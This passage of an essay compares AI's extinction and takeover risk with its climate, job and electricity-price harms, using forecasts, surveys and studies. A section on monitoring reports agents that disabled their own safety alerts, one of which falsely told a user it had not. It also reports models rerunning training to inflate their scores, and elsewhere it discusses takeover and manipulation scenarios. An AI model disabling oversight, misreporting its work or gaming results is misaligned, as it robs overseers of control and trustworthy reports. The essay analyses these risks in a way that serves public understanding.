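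RAND's study gives no probability of extinction. "We cannot rule it out" could mean a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in a million. A task that is very hard for today's AI may not be hard for a much more capable one, and Vermeer writes that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. The study also finds that extinction could not happen by accident, but a system might still aim to remove people as a step towards some other goal.

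*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, argues that RAND studied the wrong task. Conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to do anything else, including causing human extinction.

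This is a good objection to using the study to settle the question of existential risk, since a permanent takeover would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. It also weakens the fourth requirement, because an AI in control could keep people working while it built machines to replace them. The historical comparison is less convincing, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and an AI would first need a threat that frightened people as much. The group admits that all this is speculative and that calculation can do little to settle it.

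### Does AI depend on people too much to kill them?

In their 2023 essay, Richards and colleagues used a biological argument against extinction. They wrote that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment. In their view, AI doesn't compete with us for resources, because we supply its electricity, chips and networks. A superintelligence would presumably recognise this and try to preserve us, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen.

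To survive without people, AI would need a fully automated economy, from mines and shipping to chip factories and power plants. Richards and colleagues expected that to take a long time, partly because robotics progresses more slowly than software. They called each major step towards it a checkpoint, where people could see the danger growing and intervene. Building autonomous weapons of mass destruction would be another checkpoint, and Richards and colleagues wanted people to do everything possible to stop governments from passing it.

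An AI's dependence on human workers makes an early, sudden extinction less likely, but it protects people much less against losing control. An AI that needs power-station workers has a reason to keep them alive and working, but no reason to leave them in charge, and it doesn't need all eight billion of us. It might not need robots at first, because it could persuade people to help or pay them with stolen money, as the Existential Risk Observatory suggests. Richards and colleagues also considered manipulation, and recommended teaching people about it and building tools to detect it, as companies do against phishing. These measures are worth taking, but phishing still works on many people despite them.

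The argument also assumes that the AI cares about its own survival and judges its dependence correctly. A system pursuing a badly chosen goal might do neither. Nor would that dependence stop a person from using an AI-designed weapon. Richards and colleagues partly accept this, since they consider massive death from misuse a real possibility.

Checkpoints reduce the danger only if people stop at them. A company that automates one more part of its business makes money right away, while the added risk is small and shared by everyone, so no single step may seem worth refusing. The checkpoints are still useful for tracking the danger. By late 2026 the economy as a whole had clearly not passed them, though it is harder to tell whether AI research had.

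### How far off is very capable AI?

In 2025, people still commonly argued that AI progress had stalled. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* said that language models were no longer improving exponentially, as they had in 2022 and 2023, and cited OpenAI's disappointing GPT-4.5. Many researchers also doubted that predicting the next word could ever lead to artificial general intelligence, as do Hattiangadi and colleagues.

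The measurements since then don't show a stall. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives them tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists the rise:

| Year | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
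| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

That is a 1,440-fold increase, or a doubling roughly every four to five months. However, a takeover would take far more than one 12-hour task. At a 50% success rate per task, a plan that needed ten such tasks to succeed, with no retries, would work about once in a thousand attempts.

AI has also begun to solve mathematical problems that had been open for a very long time, so it is very hard to argue that AI can't produce important new ideas. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because software can check whether a proof is correct.

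The most alarming recent forecast is from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. (This is Brendan Halstead, not the Halstead who wrote *Climate change and longtermism*.)

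Lifland and colleagues' biggest single reason for their forecast is a METR estimate that Anthropic now makes AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They take this to mean that AI alone multiplies the pace by 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8). METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same formula would put AI's part between 1.2 and 2.4. The forecast therefore depends heavily on one rough estimate for one company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that these would change the main conclusion.

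Three months earlier, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance even under their most aggressive model. That is a reason to take the new evidence seriously and to put little trust in the model. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

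The best evidence on the other side is an October test by Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI asked two leading models to invent a new way of training AI, giving each 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. It compared the results with a recent method that human researchers had devised and the models had never seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Two newer models also fell short of the human method, even though they seemed to have memorised the paper describing it.

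AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies, and notes that agents do best on tasks where success is easy to verify.

These results conflict with METR's estimate less than they might seem to, because AI can make human researchers much faster without being able to replace them. Owen and Bye themselves write that progress has been exceptionally fast. AI that outperforms people at nearly everything may or may not arrive in 2027, but the claim that it must be decades away no longer has good support. If that claim were true, it would be almost enough on its own to keep p(doom) low over the coming decade.

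### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

More capable AI is dangerous only if the later steps of the argument also hold. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two incidents relevant to those steps. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team while making a repair. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as permission. Another agent, while moving a program, removed the connection to its monitoring system so that the program would match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not.

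Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI says the behaviour may be harmless "over-persistence", meaning the agents were too determined to finish the job, but that it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation. Similarly, both models in Epoch AI's test reran nearly identical training runs so that lucky variation would raise their scores. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results.

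This is evidence for a mild form of the second step, because the systems pursued something other than what their makers wanted, and did so knowingly in at least some sense. It is not evidence of a plan to gain power, because in every case the agent was trying to finish an ordinary task.

The evidence on the fourth step is mixed. OpenAI noticed both incidents and disclosed them within weeks, so people were able to correct the problem. But a safeguard that an agent can remove during a routine job would not stop one that was trying to escape. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do that, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

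### Surveys, forecasters and individuals

In a 2022 survey, 738 AI experts estimated the chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". A larger survey in 2023 asked almost 3,000 AI researchers about the chance of extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that the same researchers gave an even chance of AI doing every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047.

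In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Participants wrote down their reasons and spent months trying to persuade each other, but the two groups still disagreed widely. The tournament defined extinction strictly, as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

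| Whose estimate | What it covers | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher, 2024 | AI wiping out humanity | Below 0.01% |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Median AI expert in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Median AI expert, 2022 survey | An extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
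| Toby Ord, philosopher, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, September 2026 | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, October 2026 | Catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence | 50% |

Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his 2020 estimate for climate change. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of doom much higher, at 99.99%.

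Hardly any of these figures are for the same event. Irving's applies only if someone builds superintelligence, so a person who thought there was a 20% chance of that happening could agree with Irving and still have a p(doom) of about 10%. Hubinger's figure covers ten years and the surveys' figures cover a century or more, so Hubinger's is much more pessimistic even where the numbers are similar.

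Averages can also mislead, because a few very worried respondents can raise them far above the typical answer. In the 2023 survey the mean was 14.4% and the median was 5%, so it would be wrong to say that the typical researcher put the risk at 14%. A group in which 90 people said 5% and ten said 99% would produce both figures.

The estimates also depend on who gives them. People who already think the risk is high are more likely to work on AI safety. People at AI companies may gain from making their products sound powerful, although *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that many of the experts who signed the 2023 extinction statement are independent of the industry. Superforecasters have less at stake, but they earned their reputation on questions whose answers were soon known, and nobody has a track record at predicting extinction. They also made their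 forecasts before ChatGPT came out.

Superforecasters and experts also disagree about extinction from genetically engineered pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses the tournament's forecasts to calculate the chance that such a pandemic, if it happened, would cause extinction. The chance is 0.2% based on superforecasters' forecasts and 3.9% based on experts' forecasts. Some of their disagreement about AI is therefore probably about how easily any disaster could kill everyone.

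The same person can also give different estimates. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton put the risk above 50% based on his own reading of the evidence, but at 10% to 20% after taking other people's views into account. Yoshua Bengio explained that his 2023 estimate of about 20% roughly combined a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade with a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity on a large scale.

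Differences at each step multiply. The next table gives invented figures for two people, each step assuming that the ones before it have happened.

| Step | Doubtful person | Worried person |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes more capable than people | 50% | 90% |
| Some systems have dangerously different goals | 20% | 50% |
| They have the means to act | 20% | 70% |
| People fail to stop them | 30% | 60% |
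| The takeover ends in extinction | 50% | 60% |
| All five | 0.3% | 11% |

The two people's figures differ by at most a factor of three and a half in any row, but their results differ by a factor of nearly 40. Both people are being reasonable, which is why the range from below 1% to above 10% has lasted so long. New evidence can narrow the gap in some rows. The progress of 2026 makes a low figure for the first row harder to defend, at least over several decades, but it has much less bearing on the last row.

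Even the doubtful person's 0.3% estimate for extinction by takeover is about 150 times the 1 in 50,000 risk from data-centre warming. To reach 1 in 50,000 while keeping even odds on the first row, that person would have to put each of the other four rows at about 8%. The gap is smaller if AI sets off an industrial revolution, because the extra warming might then carry a 1 in 530 risk of extinction. But AI would probably have become very capable in that world, which would put the first row close to 100% and raise the doubtful person's takeover estimate to about 1 in 170.

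## Can gradual economic and environmental harm add up to a catastrophe?

An existential catastrophe has to be drastic and permanent, but it could take decades. People who compare AI's effect on the climate with the risk of extinction often assume that such catastrophes are sudden and that slow harms are limited. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe gradually, through many harms that people could survive if each came alone. If they are right, people worried about lost jobs and people worried about human survival may be worried about the same process.

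### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive risk comes from one abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller disruptions that weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. This doesn't require a superintelligence, because many ordinary AI systems could each damage one part of society, and the damage could spread to other parts.

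Kasirzadeh compares AI's social harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly. This shows that small acts can add up to great damage, but not that AI's social harms will. Faked videos and lost jobs have no common unit like tonnes of CO2, and people repair or forget some of the harm. These harms would build up as CO2 does only if they lasted or made each other worse.

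Kasirzadeh illustrates how they might with a scenario set in 2040, called the "perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. At first they only weaken society:

1. AI-made fakes and personalised propaganda make rational public debate almost impossible.
2. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
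3. Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens constantly, and people start to censor themselves.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

Then a shock sets off the collapse:

5. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents.
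6. Financial markets crash, and riots break out.
7. People no longer trust what they hear, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail too.
8. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Each step could plausibly follow from the last, but the scenario doesn't show why people could never recover. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected. COVID-19, for example, began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. That shows how fast a shock can spread, but most economies recovered, partly because countries could share research and vaccines.

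### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) better explains how the damage could become permanent. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. If AI does the work instead, people lose much of their influence, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people get their money by working. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of US economic output, and workers have received about 60% of output for over a century. If AI can do most work better and more cheaply, companies that keep human staff will lose business to companies that don't. People will then earn and spend less, so companies will have less reason to make what people want. Employers and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to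 replace, which would speed up the change.

Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have a reason to educate them and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and can be less responsive to their citizens. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might behave similarly. Human police and soldiers can also refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its people, and automated forces might remove that limit.

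Beliefs, customs and art have depended on people to pass them on. An ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas by themselves, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harms. AI could also test different versions of a message much faster than people learn to resist it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these three systems could easily make things worse rather than correct each other. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. People can still buy what they need, but they now rely on payments from a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If the government also regulates AI-made propaganda, it gains power over what people read. Meanwhile, AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to weaken any rules that would slow them down.

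Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people are comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have little say in what happens. In their more extreme outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities, which could end in human extinction.

The argument for gradual disempowerment requires AI that can eventually replace most human work, though not a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Anyone who considers artificial general intelligence pure speculation, as Hattiangadi and colleagues do, therefore has nearly as much reason to doubt gradual disempowerment as a sudden takeover. Kasirzadeh's scenario depends less on how capable AI becomes.

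### How one harm makes another worse

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025, *AI & Society*) divides a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several different harms, these harms will interact so that their combined effect is much worse than their sum, and this combined effect will cause an existential catastrophe.

Bales supports the second claim by describing four ways in which AI's harms could leave society less able to cope with other harms:

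- Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest and weaken governments.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and attention, as COVID-19 did in Britain, where at its peaks the health service had little spare capacity.
- Rich people could protect themselves from many of the harms, and so have less reason to use their power to stop them.
- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

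Such harms can do lasting damage together even when a country could recover from each one alone. Suppose a country can repair 10 units of damage a year. It could fully repair the damage from a cyberattack that does 6 units, or from an epidemic that does 6. If both happen in the same year, they do 12 units of damage, and 2 are still unrepaired at the end of the year.

The third claim is the most speculative, as Bales accepts. A small group might gain lasting control, or people might hand so many decisions to AI that nobody is really in charge. A weakened society might also fail to stop an AI takeover that a healthier one would have stopped, which would make gradual harm part of the takeover risk. For example, suppose someone puts the chance of extinction by takeover at 0.3% and the chance that people fail to stop dangerous AI at 30%. If gradual harms raised the second figure to 60%, they would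 have to double the first to 0.6%.

Bales gives no probability for any of this, but aims to show that the danger is plausible enough to study, much as engineers study how a space mission could fail. Bales therefore focuses on how AI could make things worse and mostly sets aside its benefits. This is a sensible way to look for dangers, but it can't show how likely they are.

### What has happened to jobs and pay

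Under all these theories, AI would weaken workers' position. So far, some groups show signs of this, especially young workers in jobs that AI can do, but there is little sign of an effect on overall employment.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, roughly 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The figure comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI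 widely, but barely changed across the broader economy.

The report names AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates may also have reduced hiring, and companies may still be correcting for overhiring during the pandemic. The timing suggests AI can't be the whole explanation, because April 2023 was less than five months after ChatGPT came out, and few employers could have replaced many workers with it by then. The result also depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued.

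Gina Raimondo, the former US commerce secretary, warns that unemployment caused by AI could destabilise American democracy, which is similar to Bales's point about unrest. She is chief executive of RAISE US, a non-profit with more than $500 million to spend on helping workers adapt to AI, according to Boak (2026) in *AI is plowing through the workplace*. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

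Payroll records give more direct evidence. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. It reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell 16% relative to other workers, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Because this is a relative figure, the total number of these jobs may have fallen by less. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than helping people do it, and they remained when the researchers left out technology firms.

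Two newer analyses found no clear effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used US survey data and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. There was still no significant rise when they included people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed, which added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

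These results may be compatible. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and becomes a restaurant manager instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower but unemployment is no higher. AI can also raise and lower demand for labour at the same time. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) separates AI's effect on a whole firm's productivity from its effect on the tasks done by particular kinds of workers. A firm that becomes more productive may grow and hire more people, even as it needs fewer workers of one kind.

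AI might also affect pay before it affects jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's chatbot Claude to do. Occupations with heavy AI use had a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 but no detectable loss of jobs. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% for service workers, while top earners saw no significant change. Edlich and Slok estimate that 5.8 million workers together lose $28 billion a year.

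That is about $4,800 per worker, which makes sense only if 6.7% is roughly the gap in pay, rather than a small change in yearly pay growth. But a 24.3% gap for service workers would then be enormous, so the figures for separate groups need checking against other data. If the overall pattern is right, AI is increasing inequality without mass unemployment, and employment figures alone would not show it.

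### Electricity prices near data centres

The IEA finds that data centres can raise or lower local electricity prices, depending on how much spare capacity the grid has and how regulators divide the costs. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, because its owners have to pay for power plants and lines however much electricity they sell. A large, steady customer can lower prices by spreading that fixed cost over more sales.

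Suppose a grid sells 20 TWh a year and has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, or 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 5 TWh a year and the grid has capacity to spare, the fixed cost falls to 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the grid instead needs new plants and lines that cost $400 million a year, the fixed cost rises to 5.6 cents. If the data centre then uses only half the electricity it was expected to buy, the fixed cost rises to 6.2 cents, and households may pay for equipment that isn't needed.

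This last case is a serious risk, because data centres often ask for bigger connections than they need at first and add servers gradually. The IEA recommends better forecasts and says special tariffs can help share the costs of new equipment fairly. Regulators can also offer faster connections to data centres that agree to use less power when the grid is short of it.

Higher electricity bills hurt poor households most, but regulators can reduce much of the harm by changing who pays. Electricity prices are therefore a weaker example of accumulating damage than CO2, although customers might pay for an unnecessary power plant for decades.

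### Where climate change fits

Climate change can make a society less able to cope with AI's other harms. The invented country can repair 10 units of damage a year. If floods and heatwaves do 3 units of damage, it can repair only 7 more, so a cyberattack that does 9 units would leave 2 unrepaired. Without the floods and heatwaves, the country could have repaired all 9.

AI has caused very little of that stress. Data centres might account for about 0.4% of the warming expected by 2100 under current policies. AI could do more harm by making societies worse at dealing with warming from all sources. A government weakened by unrest and disinformation would find it harder to build flood defences, manage food shortages or agree to cut emissions. Nobody has measured AI's effects on politics or on warming well enough to be sure which adds more to the danger from climate change.

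Some of AI's environmental and social harms also fall on the same countries. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) traces how AI producers get both raw materials and cheap labour from poorer countries. Madagascar, for instance, supplies raw materials to Japan and South Korea, and its workers prepare data for French AI companies. This data work is often badly paid and insecure, and mining often causes conflict. Sub-Saharan Africa, which includes Madagascar, is also one of the regions where Bressler expects most heat deaths to occur. This overlap makes the harms more likely to interact, but Tubaro does not measure whether one makes another worse.

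A gradual loss of control to AI could also end in extinction through pollution. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a personal estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to artificial general intelligence and die out as a result, through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. In this scenario, an automated economy could keep running without people, even if the planet became uninhabitable for them. People would die from environmental damage, but only because they had already lost control. That is very different from ordinary emissions making the planet uninhabitable while people are still in control.

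None of these accounts models how climate stress and AI's social harms would affect each other. Kasirzadeh uses climate change as an analogy but leaves environmental damage out of the 2040 scenario, where AI helps cities use resources more efficiently. Bales says in a footnote that the article doesn't cover AI's effects on the climate. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise and then collapse shortly before AI can do every task, but it leaves out governments, culture and the climate. The economic model by Ye, Tol and Wang combines AI with warming but doesn't include government collapse or war. The interaction is plausible, but there are no good estimates of its size.

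### Could people adapt or turn back?

Societies don't just absorb damage. They also repair it, and one can think of their resilience as

resilience next year = resilience this year + repairs − new damage.

Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100, and each year brings 5 units of damage and 4 of repairs. After 50 years, resilience has fallen to 50, and a shock that the society could once have survived might destroy it. If people repair 5 units a year instead, resilience never falls. A small difference in how well people adapt can therefore determine whether harm accumulates.

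Past experience with new technology gives some reason for optimism. The consultancy McKinsey expects that the US could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But its report *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) also estimates that about 11 million workers in declining occupations may have to move to new ones, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lower-paid two-fifths of jobs, so the workers who have to change occupations will often be those least able to afford it.

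Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI could be different from earlier inventions. Looms and calculators automated narrow tasks, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. If AI can do nearly all intellectual work, it may also take the jobs people would move to. This is a good answer if AI becomes that capable, but we can't yet tell from employment figures whether people will keep finding work that AI can't do.

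Slow change also gives people time to notice a problem and correct it. Kulveit and colleagues think people may notice a problem and still fail to correct it, because a country or company that limits AI could lose out to competitors that don't. They cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes. But many governments eventually restricted smoking, so even well-funded resistance can fail. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those governments still needed their citizens' work, taxes and support, and that AI might remove that need.

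This suggests that people should act while they still have influence. The economist Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents, argues that governments should aim for full employment rather than rely on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in areas such as care and education. Jobs would preserve more of workers' bargaining power than payments would, but a government that funded most of the jobs would still have a lot of power over those workers.

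### Can anyone test the theory?

If almost any bad news about AI can count as a step towards collapse, it's hard to say what would prove the theory wrong. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that accumulative risk is too complex to predict by arguing that the complexity makes the theory more realistic. She recommends monitoring many parts of society for warning signs and simulating how harms interact. That is a good case for more research, but even a realistic theory has to rule out some outcomes.

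Kulveit and colleagues' proposals are more useful here because they include specific measures, including the share of economic output that goes to workers, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture AI produces, and how complicated laws become. If AI did a large part of the world's work while workers' share of output stayed near 60%, that would be strong evidence against the economic part of their argument. A steep fall would support it, although other causes could also reduce the share.

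So far, AI's measured effect on workers' share of the US economy is tiny. Even if all of Edlich and Slok's $28 billion went from workers to company owners, workers' share of the roughly $30 trillion economy would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points.

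## How should a likely, limited harm be weighed against an unlikely, extreme one?

AI's emissions will probably kill some people whatever happens, while most forecasters think AI will probably not wipe out humanity. Climate harm is therefore more likely. But how much a harm matters also depends on its size, who suffers it and how much anyone can do about it.

### The break-even risk

One way to compare the two harms is to find the extinction risk at which both would cost the same number of lives on average:

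break-even risk = deaths from AI's emissions ÷ deaths in an extinction.

At one death for every 4,434 tonnes of CO2, data centres' emissions up to 2100 would kill about 5.6 million people. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. Extinction therefore has the greater expected harm if AI's chance of causing it this century is above about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,500. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is over five times that threshold, and the median expert's 3% is more than forty times. Yann LeCun's estimate of below 0.01% is under the threshold, so by his estimate the emissions have the greater expected harm.

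The answer changes if AI transforms the economy while climate policy stays weak. The extra 0.8°C of warming in that case would take about 1,800 billion tonnes of CO2, which would kill about 400 million people at the same number of tonnes per death.

| Source of the warming | Deaths | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, at 7,309 tonnes per death | 3.4 million | 0.04% |
| Data centres, at 4,434 tonnes per death | 5.6 million | 0.07% |
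| Data centres plus extra oil and gas, at 7,309 tonnes per death | 22 million | 0.27% |
| An AI industrial revolution, at 4,434 tonnes per death | 400 million | 5% |

The third row assumes that enabled emissions continue for 75 years at the Alpines' high estimate of 1.8 billion tonnes a year. Even then, the break-even risk is below the superforecasters' median. Only the last row has a break-even risk above both the superforecasters' and the experts' medians.

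All these sums are fragile, partly because they count only deaths from heat and cold. If hunger, disease and war made the death toll from data centres ten times as high, the second row's break-even risk would be 0.7%, and the superforecasters' median would fall below it. The sums also include future people whom warming would kill but leave out future people who would never be born after an extinction, which makes the break-even risk too high for anyone who cares about both groups.

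More seriously, the 400 million figure is too high for deaths by 2100, since all human emissions together cause only 83 million by then in Bressler's scenario with 4.1°C of warming. The figure applies a ratio for a tonne emitted in 2020 to AI's emissions, most of which come much later in this case. If AI caused half of the 83 million deaths, the break-even risk would be about 0.5%. Counting deaths after 2100 would raise that risk again, perhaps by a lot.

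### Is this Pascal's wager?

Richards and colleagues object that worrying about extinction by AI resembles Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the punishment for wrongly disbelieving, eternal damnation, is infinite. An infinite punishment multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the wager works however unlikely God's existence is. Richards and colleagues argue that the same logic would require a person to give up community, family and politics to become a monk.

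The break-even calculation does not have this flaw. It counts extinction as 8.2 billion deaths, which is a finite number, so the expected harm from climate change is larger if the probability of extinction is low enough.

Probabilities can still be too small to use sensibly. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* suggests that people can learn to reason about chances of 1 in 100 or even 1 in 10,000, but mostly confuse themselves at 1 in a billion. It criticises arguments that multiply septillions of future beings by a 1 in a sextillion chance of helping them. A chance of 1 in 1,500 is in the range people handle all the time. Pilots, for instance, practise for engine failures that most of them will never experience.

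In a puzzle philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but a big enough reward seems to make paying worthwhile. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a "many muggers" reply, modelled on the objection that Pascal ignored other possible gods. If you might just as easily get a huge reward by keeping your wallet, the stranger's offer gives you no reason to hand it over. This reply works well against a danger that someone has made up, but less well against AI takeover, because there are specific reasons to think that building very capable AI raises the risk of extinction. AI might also prevent other disasters, such as pandemics, and a full comparison would subtract that benefit from the added risk.

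Richards and colleagues also argue that if AI researchers really thought extinction plausible, they would want to stop all AI research or outlaw the chips it uses, and most don't. But a person can take a risk seriously and still doubt that a ban would work. Hinton, Bengio and others have since called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* quotes this demand.

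They also compare AI with asteroids. A large asteroid could wipe us out, yet governments spend little on deflecting one because a strike is improbable and the money would do more good on problems such as climate change. That is reasonable for asteroids, whose risk scientists usually put at about one in a million per century or less, but the superforecasters' estimate for AI is thousands of times higher.

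### When the probabilities are guesses

Astronomers can estimate the probability of an asteroid impact by counting asteroids and craters, but there are no past AI takeovers to count. A critic could therefore accept the principle of multiplying a harm's probability by its severity and still refuse to apply it here, because the probability of a takeover is a guess. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) takes roughly this view. It ranks AI's dangers by how well researchers have documented them and how easily people can act on them, and puts present harms such as lost jobs first. It warns that people may come to accept such harms as necessary to prevent an apocalypse.

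The break-even calculation only requires judging whether the risk is above or below a threshold, so a rough estimate can be enough. Someone who distrusts the forecasts can discount them and see whether the answer changes. Dividing the experts' 3% by ten gives 0.3%, which is still well above the threshold of 0.07%. Dividing the superforecasters' 0.38% by ten gives about 0.04%, which is below it. So for data centres alone, a sceptic can reasonably reach either conclusion. Ignoring the risk because nobody can measure it would also be a guess, since it treats the risk as zero.

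Deciding where to spend money also requires estimating what it would achieve. Suppose, with invented figures, that a billion dollars could either cut data centres' emissions by 5% or reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.99%. The first would save about 280,000 lives and the second 820,000 on average. If the money reduced the extinction risk by a tenth as much, the climate project would be better. Engineers know how to replace a gas plant and can measure the result, whereas nobody can be sure that a given piece of safety research lowers the risk at all. This difference in certainty is a stronger reason to favour climate projects than the greater likelihood of climate harm.

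### Who bears the harm

Expected-death calculations count all deaths equally. Many people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and that a company owes more to the people it is harming than to people it might harm. A company that runs gas turbines without filters beside a neighbourhood wrongs the people who breathe the fumes, and the fact that an AI takeover would be worse doesn't excuse it.

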